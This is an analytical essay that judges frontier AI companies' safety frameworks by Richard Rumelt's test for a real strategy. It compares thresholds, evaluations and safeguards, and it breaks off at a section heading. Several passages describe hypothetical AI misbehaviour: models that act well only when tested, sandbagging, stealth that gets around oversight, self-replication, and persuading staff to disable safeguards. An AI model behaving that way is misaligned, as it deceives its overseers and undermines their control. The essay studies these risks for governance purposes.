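# Do frontier AI safety frameworks contain a diagnosis, or only goals and commitments?

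## What frontier AI safety frameworks are

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will check its most capable models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if it finds that ability. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models of the day. Severe harm here means harm on the scale of a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Companies handle everyday problems, such as biased or false answers, under other policies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

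The companies write these documents themselves, publish them on their own websites and amend them over time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines them in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and releasing advanced models at an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses the word "voluntary" in its first sentence, although California law now requires large developers to publish such a framework.

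The decisions at stake are whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and to whom, how freely the company's own staff may use it, and how closely to guard it against theft. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, and they share their decision with the board.

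### How the original mechanism works

The early frameworks shared a mechanism, the if-then commitment: if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company will have certain protections in place or will not proceed. For example, a person with an undergraduate biology degree might want to make and release a known disease agent.

The company starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm and how. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) contains a short one for amateurs misusing biological agents. Many dangerous agents are out of an amateur's reach because amateurs don't know how harmful the agents could be, or how to obtain and misuse them. A chatbot that suggested plausible plans or gave detailed instructions would remove that obstacle. The worrying capability is therefore supplying what an amateur lacks, which is narrower than knowing a lot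 of biology. Experts get a separate threat model because they already have the basic knowledge and might use the AI to develop something new.

Next the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger protections than the company's usual ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm by the route described in the threat model. For the biology graduate, the 2024 threshold is the point at which a model can significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Other companies set similar thresholds, often referring to a person with some science training. Anthropic's refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives the example of someone who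 has taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. Microsoft uses a medium-skilled actor with a science or engineering education.

All of these lines are defined by how much a model helps compared with some baseline. OpenAI's 2025 edition uses the tools available in 2021. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind now uses a world with no generative AI. The choice of baseline matters because if a company compared each new model with the previous year's chatbots, a long series of small improvements could eventually give the graduate enough help to make a weapon without any single model crossing the line.

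The company then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Evaluations for this threat can take several forms. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to examine how much access to the model helps novices. It also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

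A model that fails a careless evaluation may still help the graduate once somebody prompts it better. Testers therefore try to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of the model that it had tuned for the misuse in question and left without safeguards, to approximate the worst case.

Another problem is that a model in training can cross a threshold between rounds of tests. In 2024 Google DeepMind addressed this with early warning evaluations, which a model should pass some way before it reaches the threshold. The company aimed to repeat these tests after every three months of fine-tuning and whenever "effective compute" had grown sixfold. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold, more than enough to require another round.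 OpenAI's beta framework required new tests after a twofold increase. In October 2024 Anthropic settled on a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements, after finding that its earlier three-month cycle pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

If the model passes, which here is a bad result, the company needs two kinds of safeguards. The first are meant to keep the graduate from getting the model's dangerous knowledge. They include training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring for suspicious use. Anthropic's version also includes exemptions for trusted users and bounties for outsiders who find a way past the filters. The second kind protects the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model privately, without the company's filters, and remove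 its refusals. Google DeepMind's first framework had five security levels for weights, ranging from ordinary corporate practice, such as multi-factor authentication, to a level at which people would generally have no access to the weights.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it applies ASL-3 to models that could help the biology graduate. The threat model affects which safeguards ASL-3 includes. In May 2025 Anthropic reasoned that this threat depends on large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. Partly for that reason, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of adversaries that ASL-3 security has to stop.

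OpenAI's beta framework had the most mechanical rule for what to do if safeguards aren't ready or don't work. The company would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below with safeguards. For example, a model that could help the biology graduate make a weapon would rate high, so OpenAI could keep developing it but could release it only if safeguards brought the score down to medium. If a model could still help someone with no training make a known weapon, even with safeguards, it would rate critical and development would stop.

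Google DeepMind's commitment was more flexible. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take extra steps, such as more precise tests, to ensure that the model did not cross the threshold unprotected. Anthropic made the broadest commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote that commitment in February 2026.

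### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19, 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework on December 18. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a framework on May 17, 2024. It described the framework as exploratory and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025.

At the AI Seoul Summit, also in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies: the three early ones and those from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the American coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati AI group G42.

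METR compared the twelve on nine elements, and the result is less uniform than the shared vocabulary would lead one to expect.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
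| Set times for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards of some kind. Capability thresholds, the "if" half of the mechanism, are less common. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. Some companies also leave out part or all of the promise to stop. Amazon and xAI give conditions for halting deployment but not development, Magic gives them for development but not deployment, and Cohere gives neither. Cohere's framework also addresses a different sort of danger from the biology case. Its main concerns include malicious software, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

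### The editions in force in December 2026

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued nine editions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind published four in 23 months. OpenAI has used its second edition since April 2025.

The companies' frameworks have become less alike over these revisions. OpenAI simplified its framework by replacing four grades with two thresholds, High and Critical. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at that level must have adequate safeguards before release. Critical covers abilities that could create unprecedented routes to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. The biology graduate with a known agent is an example of High, and an expert who uses the model to develop a highly dangerous new agent is an example of Critical.

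Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds a Tracked Capability Level below its single Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The critical level covers help to people with low to medium resources that leads to additional harm on a severe scale. The tracked level covers help to the same people where the harm would be significant but not severe, with proportionate safeguards. There is also an alert threshold just below each critical level, which Rijo describes as a sign that a model may reach that level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks to a standard that Google DeepMind associates with protection against insiders and attackers who don't work for a state.

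Anthropic loosened the link between thresholds and fixed lists of controls. In 2023 "ASL" could refer to a class of models or a set of protections. From October 2024 it referred only to protections, and Anthropic now uses it only for protections on existing models. For more capable future models, the company found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. In the biology graduate example, the developer should have a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the company's products or stealing the weights.

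In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a version under a new name. It announced the new version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it significantly updated and more rigorous. The Microsoft, Amazon and xAI documents below are the ones METR listed in December 2025.

| Company | Document | Latest edition | The company's terms for its thresholds |
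|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025 (revision announced August 2026) | High and Critical capability |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 8, 2026 | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds (in the previous edition) |
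| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025 | Low, medium, high and critical risk levels |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025 | Critical Capability Thresholds |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025 | Quantitative thresholds |

OpenAI's entry is the most likely to change soon, because the company is rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two events in the summer of 2026 prompted the rewrite: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met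 that threshold.

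## How to tell a strategy from a list of goals

A company can sincerely promise to keep its models safe without having worked out how. Richard Rumelt, a professor of strategy at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied this problem in business and government, where leaders often announce a goal and call it a strategy. In *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy*, Rumelt (2011) writes that a leader may set goals and leave other people to work out how to meet them, but should then be honest and call this goal setting.

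Rumelt sees a strategy as a response to an important challenge. Its basic structure, which he calls the kernel, has three parts. A diagnosis explains the nature of the challenge and identifies one or two aspects of a messy situation as critical. A guiding policy is the overall approach to the obstacle in the diagnosis. Rumelt compares it to a signpost, which marks the direction without giving the details of the trip. Coherent actions are the steps and commitments of resources that carry out the policy and support one another. He counts these actions as part of the strategy, and thinks executives who complain of good strategy but poor "execution" have usually only set goals.

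In McKinsey Quarterly's *The perils of bad strategy*, Rumelt illustrates the three parts with the chipmaker Nvidia, a struggling start-up in 1995. Its first product had failed and a rival had taken the lead in 3-D graphics. The diagnosis was that Nvidia was losing the performance race. The guiding policy was to release a better chip every six months, when the industry norm was eighteen. One team working at the normal pace could not do that, so Nvidia formed three teams on overlapping schedules. To keep to the six-month cycle, it also invested in simulation to avoid delays in making the chips, and took back control of the driver software from the firms that sold its boards.

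In a later book, *The Crux* (2022), Rumelt put more weight on choosing a difficulty that one can overcome. "Crux" is a climbers' word for the hardest part of a route. Zokri's *Rumelt's kernel of good strategy*, a guide for managers, defines the crux of a challenge as the pivotal point that is also solvable. In an example from the 2011 book, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to design a moon lander when nobody knew what the surface was like. Their colleague Phyllis Buwalda wrote a specification that assumed firm, fairly level ground, which gave them a problem they could solve. If she had been wrong, they would have lost an unmanned spacecraft.

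### Four signs of a bad strategy

Rumelt lists four signs of a bad strategy: failure to face the challenge, mistaking goals for strategy, bad objectives, and fluff. His main example of failure to face the challenge is International Harvester, an American maker of farm equipment and trucks. In July 1979 its planners combined the plans of five divisions into a corporate plan. They discussed each segment of the farm business in detail and intended to strengthen the dealer network, cut manufacturing costs, and raise the company's share of the farm equipment market from 16 to 20 percent. In a graph, they projected that profits would recover at once and then rise steadily.

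The planners did not mention that Harvester's factories were grossly inefficient, or that it had the worst labor relations in American industry. As a result, its profit margin had long been about half that of its competitors, and neither new equipment nor pressure on managers to win market share would change that. Cutting overhead improved reported profits for a year or two. Then workers went on strike for six months, and the company quickly began to collapse. It sold the farm equipment business, which had been the core of the firm since the McCormick reaper.

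The plan was very detailed, so a reader who judged it by the number of topics it covered would have rated it highly. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a long safety framework.

The other signs are easier to spot. One is mistaking goals for strategy. The head of a graphic-arts company told Rumelt that his strategy was the "20/20 plan", which meant growing revenue by 20 percent a year with a profit margin of at least 20 percent. When Rumelt asked what would have to happen for the company to achieve this, the executive talked about the will to win. Another sign is bad objectives. Some are an unsorted heap, like the plan from a small city in the Pacific Northwest that had 47 strategies and 178 action items, including "create a strategic plan" as item 122. Others are "blue sky" objectives, which restate the problem as if it were a step towards solving it. An AI company would do this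 if it listed "ensure that our models are aligned" among its actions. The last sign is fluff. Rumelt quotes a bank whose fundamental strategy was "customer-centric intermediation", but intermediation means taking deposits and lending the money out, which is what any bank does.

Several AI companies open their frameworks with lofty language. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* begins with a vision of personal superintelligence for everyone, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with a mission to benefit all of humanity, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) with a sentence about understanding the universe. Rumelt criticizes plans that offer such statements instead of a strategy, so such an opening shouldn't count for or against a framework.

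### A reading test

Rumelt's account leads to four questions that a reader can ask about any framework.

1. Does the company name a difficulty and its cause? It passes if it identifies an obstacle to keeping risk low and explains why the obstacle exists. "AI safety is challenging" fails. So does a mere symptom. Kay, in *Avoiding fluff is surest route to success*, makes this point about business, where declining market share is only the symptom of the problem. In AI, frequent jailbreaks would be a symptom, and the cause might be that the filters have to let through legitimate questions that look much like dangerous ones.

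2. Would a different diagnosis have led to a different policy? The company passes if a reader can substitute a rival diagnosis and see that the policy no longer makes sense. Rumelt's account of the Iraq war shows such a change. American units had been running search-and-destroy missions from secure bases, which would suit a war where the main difficulty was killing enough insurgents. In 2007 General David Petraeus worked from a different diagnosis. Civilians who feared retaliation would not give the army the information it needed, so he shifted the effort from patrols to protecting them.

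3. Does the policy rule anything out? It passes if it excludes at least one thing that a sensible company might want to do. In 1992 the executives of Digital Equipment Corporation, a declining computer maker, could not agree whether to concentrate on complete computers, on solving customers' problems or on chips. They compromised on a statement about high-quality products and leadership in data processing. Nobody had to give up anything to accept it, and it could not guide a decision.

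4. Does each action have an owner, resources and a date, and does it follow from the policy? The company passes if its main actions meet all of these conditions. The demand for resources is Rumelt's own. The date is a guard against something he noticed about overlong plans, which is that planners label them "long term" so that nobody has to start today. He doesn't insist on a named owner, but without one an outsider can't tell who is responsible when the date passes.

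A company can pass with a strategy that won't work, because these questions are only about whether it has one. This focus fits Rumelt's view, as reported in Harney's *Book Review and Commentary*, that the real problem is companies having no strategy at all rather than the wrong one.

### Why a threat model is not a diagnosis

A diagnosis is an account of why safety is hard to achieve. AI companies explain at some length in their frameworks how things could go wrong, but much of this is threat modeling, which covers what harm could occur and how, and is easy to mistake for a diagnosis.

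Three companies could publish the same threat model, in which a biology graduate gets help from a chatbot, and still need different strategies. If the first company's tests can't settle whether its model gives enough help to matter, it should spend money on better tests and add safeguards before it has proof. The second company may have good tests but expect a rival to release an equally capable model with weak safeguards. It would gain little from more testing and should put its effort into agreements or regulation. If the third company's filters can't distinguish the graduate's questions from a vaccine researcher's, it needs a way to check who its users are.

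Threat models often name an obstacle, but one that faces the attacker rather than the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, identifies scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing new biological weapons. A well-funded team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the worry is that a model could take the specialist's place. Anthropic can work out from this which ability to look for, but not why it might fail to find or contain that ability.

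The line between a threat model and a diagnosis is less clear for misalignment. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could cause harm, so it belongs in a threat model. It would also make the company's evidence unreliable, which is one reason safety is hard. A passage about such a model is a diagnosis to the extent that it explains how the deception would affect the company's tests.

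This field has three obvious candidates for a diagnosis. Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, because a poor score may come from a weak test rather than a weak model. Competition penalizes caution, because a company that waits can lose ground to one that doesn't. And nobody can yet show that a model is aligned, meaning it will behave as its developer intended even when nobody is checking.

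Rumelt would want a company to choose among these problems, or at least rank them, because they can call for opposite responses. Doubts about measurement are a reason to delay a release, while fear of a less careful rival can be a reason not to delay.

### Two invented frameworks

Here is a framework for Larkfield, an imaginary AI company:

> Larkfield is committed to building advanced AI that is safe and benefits everyone. Its models could one day help malicious actors develop biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Larkfield will test its models every six months for these capabilities, apply robust safeguards in proportion to the risk, and protect its model weights with strong security. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the company will take appropriate measures, which may include delaying its release. A safety committee will oversee this work, and Larkfield will review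 the framework every year.

Larkfield would do fairly well on a checklist of the nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It has safeguards, security for weights, oversight, a process for updates, set times for evaluations and a vague condition for halting deployment. But it fails all four questions. Its sentence about weapons is a thin threat model, with no explanation of why the danger is hard to manage. Since it has no diagnosis, there is none to replace with a rival diagnosis. Words such as "appropriate" and "in proportion" don't rule anything out, because Larkfield could release any model and say that its measures had been appropriate. The actions have no budget, and although the committee oversees them, nobody is responsible for carrying them out.

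Northgate, also imaginary, has a framework of about the same length:

> Northgate's tests understate what its models can do. Its testers have a few weeks with each model, while the public has years and keeps finding new prompts and tools. Northgate will therefore never treat a low score as a reason to release a model with lighter safeguards. Every new model will carry the full biology filters for at least its first year in public use. The head of safeguards has twelve engineers and must have the filters working by March 1, before the next release. The head of testing has eight staff and 5 percent of the company's computing power. From April 1 they will retest every released model each quarter, using the best methods outsiders have found.

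Northgate says its tests understate what models can do because the public has more time and more ideas than the testers. This diagnosis names both a difficulty and its cause. If Northgate had decided that its main difficulty was competition, a year of full filters on every model would look like a mistake, because it could lose biology customers to a rival. The policy rules out the tempting option of releasing a low-scoring model with fewer restrictions. The filters and the retests each have an owner, resources and a date. The filters carry out the policy, and the retests measure how far the original scores fell short, so Northgate can learn whether its diagnosis was right.

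Unlike Larkfield, Northgate has said enough that an outsider can check in April whether it did what it promised, and can argue that it has picked the wrong problem. This doesn't make Northgate safe. It has said nothing about misalignment or stolen weights, and eight people may be too few. Larkfield's staff could be more careful in practice.

### MIRI's review of five frameworks

The complaint that AI companies lack a strategy is not new. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) made it in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The review appeared on April 9, 2025, in a series whose authors speak for themselves and not for all of MIRI. It argued that the companies had outlined no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk, that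 their mechanisms left dangerous gaps, and that they communicated in ways that hid the hard problems.

The reviewers compare developing frontier AI to walking through a minefield. A good framework should help a company avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones it can't yet detect. They found that most companies tried to avoid known mines, some briefly addressed better detection, and there was little provision for undetected mines. Google DeepMind, for instance, derived its thresholds from the main "foreseeable" paths to harm. Meta counted a scenario only if it could identify and simulate a causal pathway. Collman and colleagues point out that failing to find a pathway doesn't mean none exists.

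The reviewers wanted each company to estimate the total risk it was creating, including from dangers it hadn't thought of, and to stop if the risk exceeded the expected benefits. None of the five companies had a process for putting a probability on that risk. The reviewers argue that even an order-of-magnitude guess is useful, since a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2 percent chance, and that publishing a number lets other people dispute it. They add that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

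The reviewers' standard is different from Rumelt's. Northgate would fail it because it gives no estimate of total risk. A company could also publish a careful estimate of 5 percent without explaining why the figure is hard to reduce. It would then satisfy much of what the reviewers ask but have no diagnosis. "No adequate strategy" in the review means roughly that the plans would not keep the risk acceptably low. The reviewers think an extinction-level disaster is very likely and don't expect the companies to find adequate protections against a misaligned superintelligence, so few plans could satisfy them. But they say that a reader who worries only about smaller catastrophes can still see the plans' weaknesses.

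Some of their findings fit the reading test. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise to manage its finances so it could afford a pause in training. By 2025 Anthropic still promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but it had dropped the promise to plan for a pause. In the test's terms, the pause was an action that no longer had resources behind it. Google DeepMind wrote that its response to an inadequately protected model "may" involve putting development on hold, wording that doesn't exclude any other response.

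All five companies have since replaced the texts that the reviewers read. The oldest was the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company replaced six days after the review. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document about legal requirements, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The reviewers read version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had taken effect nine days before the review. Six editions have followed it. They read version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists two later versions. Meta replaced its text, also from February 2025, with a new framework in April 2026.

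In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), xAI promised an update within three months, but the August 2025 version is dated six months after the draft. The latest edition, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), is dated June 30.

The review is therefore weak evidence about the frameworks of late 2026, and at least one of its complaints is out of date. The reviewers objected that Anthropic had never published an analysis weighing the risk it creates against the good it does. Anthropic's policy now requires periodic Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk and give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify it. This only partly meets the objection, because the reviewers had asked for numbers and the headline claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

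### The objection that strategy emerges from practice

Some management scholars, of whom Henry Mintzberg is the best known, would say it is a mistake to look for a strategy in a document at all. In *Strategy Safari*, Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel (2020) distinguish a deliberate strategy, which an organization plans in advance, from an emergent one, which is an unplanned pattern in what people did. Their best-known example is Honda's arrival in the United States in 1959. Honda's managers hoped to sell large motorcycles, but these broke down on long American roads. Meanwhile, the managers ran errands around Los Angeles on Honda's 50cc bikes, people asked where they could buy one, and the small bikes made Honda well known.

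AI companies could make a similar argument. They were writing rules for a technology with little track record, and perhaps they could discover their main difficulty only by testing and releasing models. A confident diagnosis in 2023 might have been wrong. The frameworks' history gives this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called theirs a "living document", and Anthropic described competition between developers as a collective action problem in its third version, after more than two years of experience.

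But that example also shows that a company can write down a diagnosis once it has learned one. Inexperience is a poor excuse for omitting a diagnosis from a ninth edition, even if it was a good excuse in the first. Rumelt doesn't think a strategy has to be right from the start, either. In a chapter on strategy as a kind of science, he treats a leader's plan as a hypothesis and its results as evidence. A written diagnosis makes this kind of learning easier because people can see when it turns out to be wrong.

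The consequences of mistakes also differ. Honda could recover from some broken motorcycles, just as NASA could have recovered from losing an unmanned lander. An AI company can't safely wait for a biological attack to find out which of its models gives too much help. This is why if-then commitments have the company decide on its response before the danger arrives. A framework that relies on them is an attempt at deliberate strategy, and it is fair to judge it as one.

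Mintzberg's point still means that a reader has to look at what a company did as well as what it published. The company may argue that its framework was never meant to be its strategy. It may also have a strategy that it never wrote down, if its decisions about dangerous models follow a consistent pattern that the framework doesn't describe.

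## Which dangers the frameworks name, and whether they admit how hard these are to measure

A safety framework's list of dangers is the first place to look for a diagnosis. The table compares the lists now in force at the first three companies to publish frameworks. It draws on version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models.

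| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: help to people with low to medium resources that adds harm on a severe scale. Tracked: help to the same people, with significant harm |
| New biological or chemical weapons | A model can stand in for one of a few hundred top specialists | Critical: an expert can create a highly dangerous new agent, or the model can make a new or regulated one with no human help | No separate threshold |
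| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under research, no threshold | Same thresholds as biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | None | High: automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a bare goal | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
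| Automated AI research | A model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed | Critical: AI progress well above historical rates, or a model that can automate any Google team working on AI capabilities |
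| Misaligned models | Heavily used models that could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Under research, no threshold | Tracked: enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Manipulation | None | Dropped in 2025 | Critical (exploratory): systematically changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings |

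All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. They differ on almost everything else, most of all on cyberattacks. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, which means that the model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. It says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere, for example in its Usage Policy.

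The companies also mean different things by "severe." OpenAI defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic compares the harm from new biological weapons with COVID-19. Google DeepMind distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm but gives no figure for either, so an outsider can't tell which of its two thresholds would cover an attack that killed 500 people. OpenAI's definition excludes that attack unless it also gravely injured many more people or caused enormous economic damage.

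Four other companies have shorter lists. Amazon has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research. Microsoft tracks the same weapons and cyber operations, plus "advanced autonomy". Meta's February 2025 edition covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In August 2025 xAI divided its risks into malicious use and loss of control, and set numerical limits for both. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. Outsiders can check figures like these more easily than a threshold like "meaningful help to novices". But xAI's figures measure how a model responds in a test, not what it could do for someone who gets past its refusals.

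### How each company chooses its dangers

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. It tracks a capability closely, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
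- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those people, using tools like the ones available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after the event.

The case of the biology graduate with a known disease agent meets all five criteria. The chatbot's advice could lead to an outbreak, and OpenAI has tests for this risk. Thousands could die, the graduate could not have done it with the tools of 2021, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

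OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion. The second edition dropped it, and OpenAI explained that persuasion risks don't fit the definition of severe harm. It added that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on labeling the origin of AI-made content.

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons down to a second list, the Research Categories, for dangers it studies without setting a threshold. One reason is that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialized equipment. The other is that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

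OpenAI says Meta's earlier framework partly inspired these criteria. Meta required a causal pathway that it could simulate, which already meant some kind of test, but OpenAI made measurability a separate condition.

Google DeepMind relies more on judgment. It uses its own taxonomies, its experts and outside research to identify a wide range of possible risks, then picks the areas where early evidence suggests that significant or severe harm is most likely. Unlike OpenAI, it kept a threshold for manipulation, although it calls research on the subject "nascent" and warns that it may change the threshold substantially. So a company can put a danger on its main list before knowing how to measure it well.

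Version 3.1 also goes further on misalignment, which earlier versions treated as an exploratory topic. It adds a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in. The threshold is worded cautiously, since a model reaches it when it has enough of both that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Like the tracked level for weapons, this one brings lighter measures than a Critical Capability Level does.

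Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to set out the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, rather than giving a general rule. Its threshold for automated research covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company tests only for automation of AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess" than the others.

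These lists are not diagnoses, because companies with similar lists have different policies. All three companies worry about novices using AI to cause harm with a pathogen and about automated AI research. But OpenAI calls for halting development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic no longer ties future thresholds to fixed sets of controls.

OpenAI's criteria contain part of a diagnosis. A software company can normally release a product, watch what goes wrong and fix it. The "instantaneous or irremediable" condition identifies cases where that method fails because the damage is done before anyone can respond. This makes safety harder here than in ordinary software, and it explains why OpenAI has to judge a model before releasing it. But the criteria don't explain why that judgment is difficult. Instead, they include only dangers that OpenAI believes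 it can measure.

### Dangers that nobody can measure

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the criteria leave out any danger that nobody can yet specify or measure. Such a danger could be as likely and as deadly as the ones on the list.

Persuasion is the clearest case. OpenAI's first framework set the Critical level for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could presumably talk an employee into switching off a safeguard, and a law about labeling AI-made images would do little to stop it. Mowshowitz accepts that society must respond to many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the risk. He asked o3, an OpenAI model, and its answer was that the company's argument was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing"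 and that persuasion should return at least as a research category.

There is also a good case against setting thresholds that nobody can measure. A threshold is meant to trigger a response, and if nobody can tell when a model has reached it, it either triggers nothing or leaves the decision to whoever argues most persuasively. Anthropic's 2023 policy shows the problem with setting a threshold too early. It included one for autonomous replication, meaning a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, didn't require its stronger set of safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

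Rumelt would have some sympathy with starting from the measurable dangers. Buwalda's moon specification was useful because it gave the engineers a problem they could solve.

I think it is reasonable to require that a danger be measurable before it can set off an automatic response, but not before a company starts watching for it. OpenAI comes close to that position with its Research Categories, which include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (doing worse on a test than under real conditions). The company promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories and can promote them later, but it lists only "potential" responses. A model could become extremely good at undermining safeguards without reaching any threshold, as long as it stayed below High in biology, cyberattacks and self-improvement.

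### What the companies say about measurement

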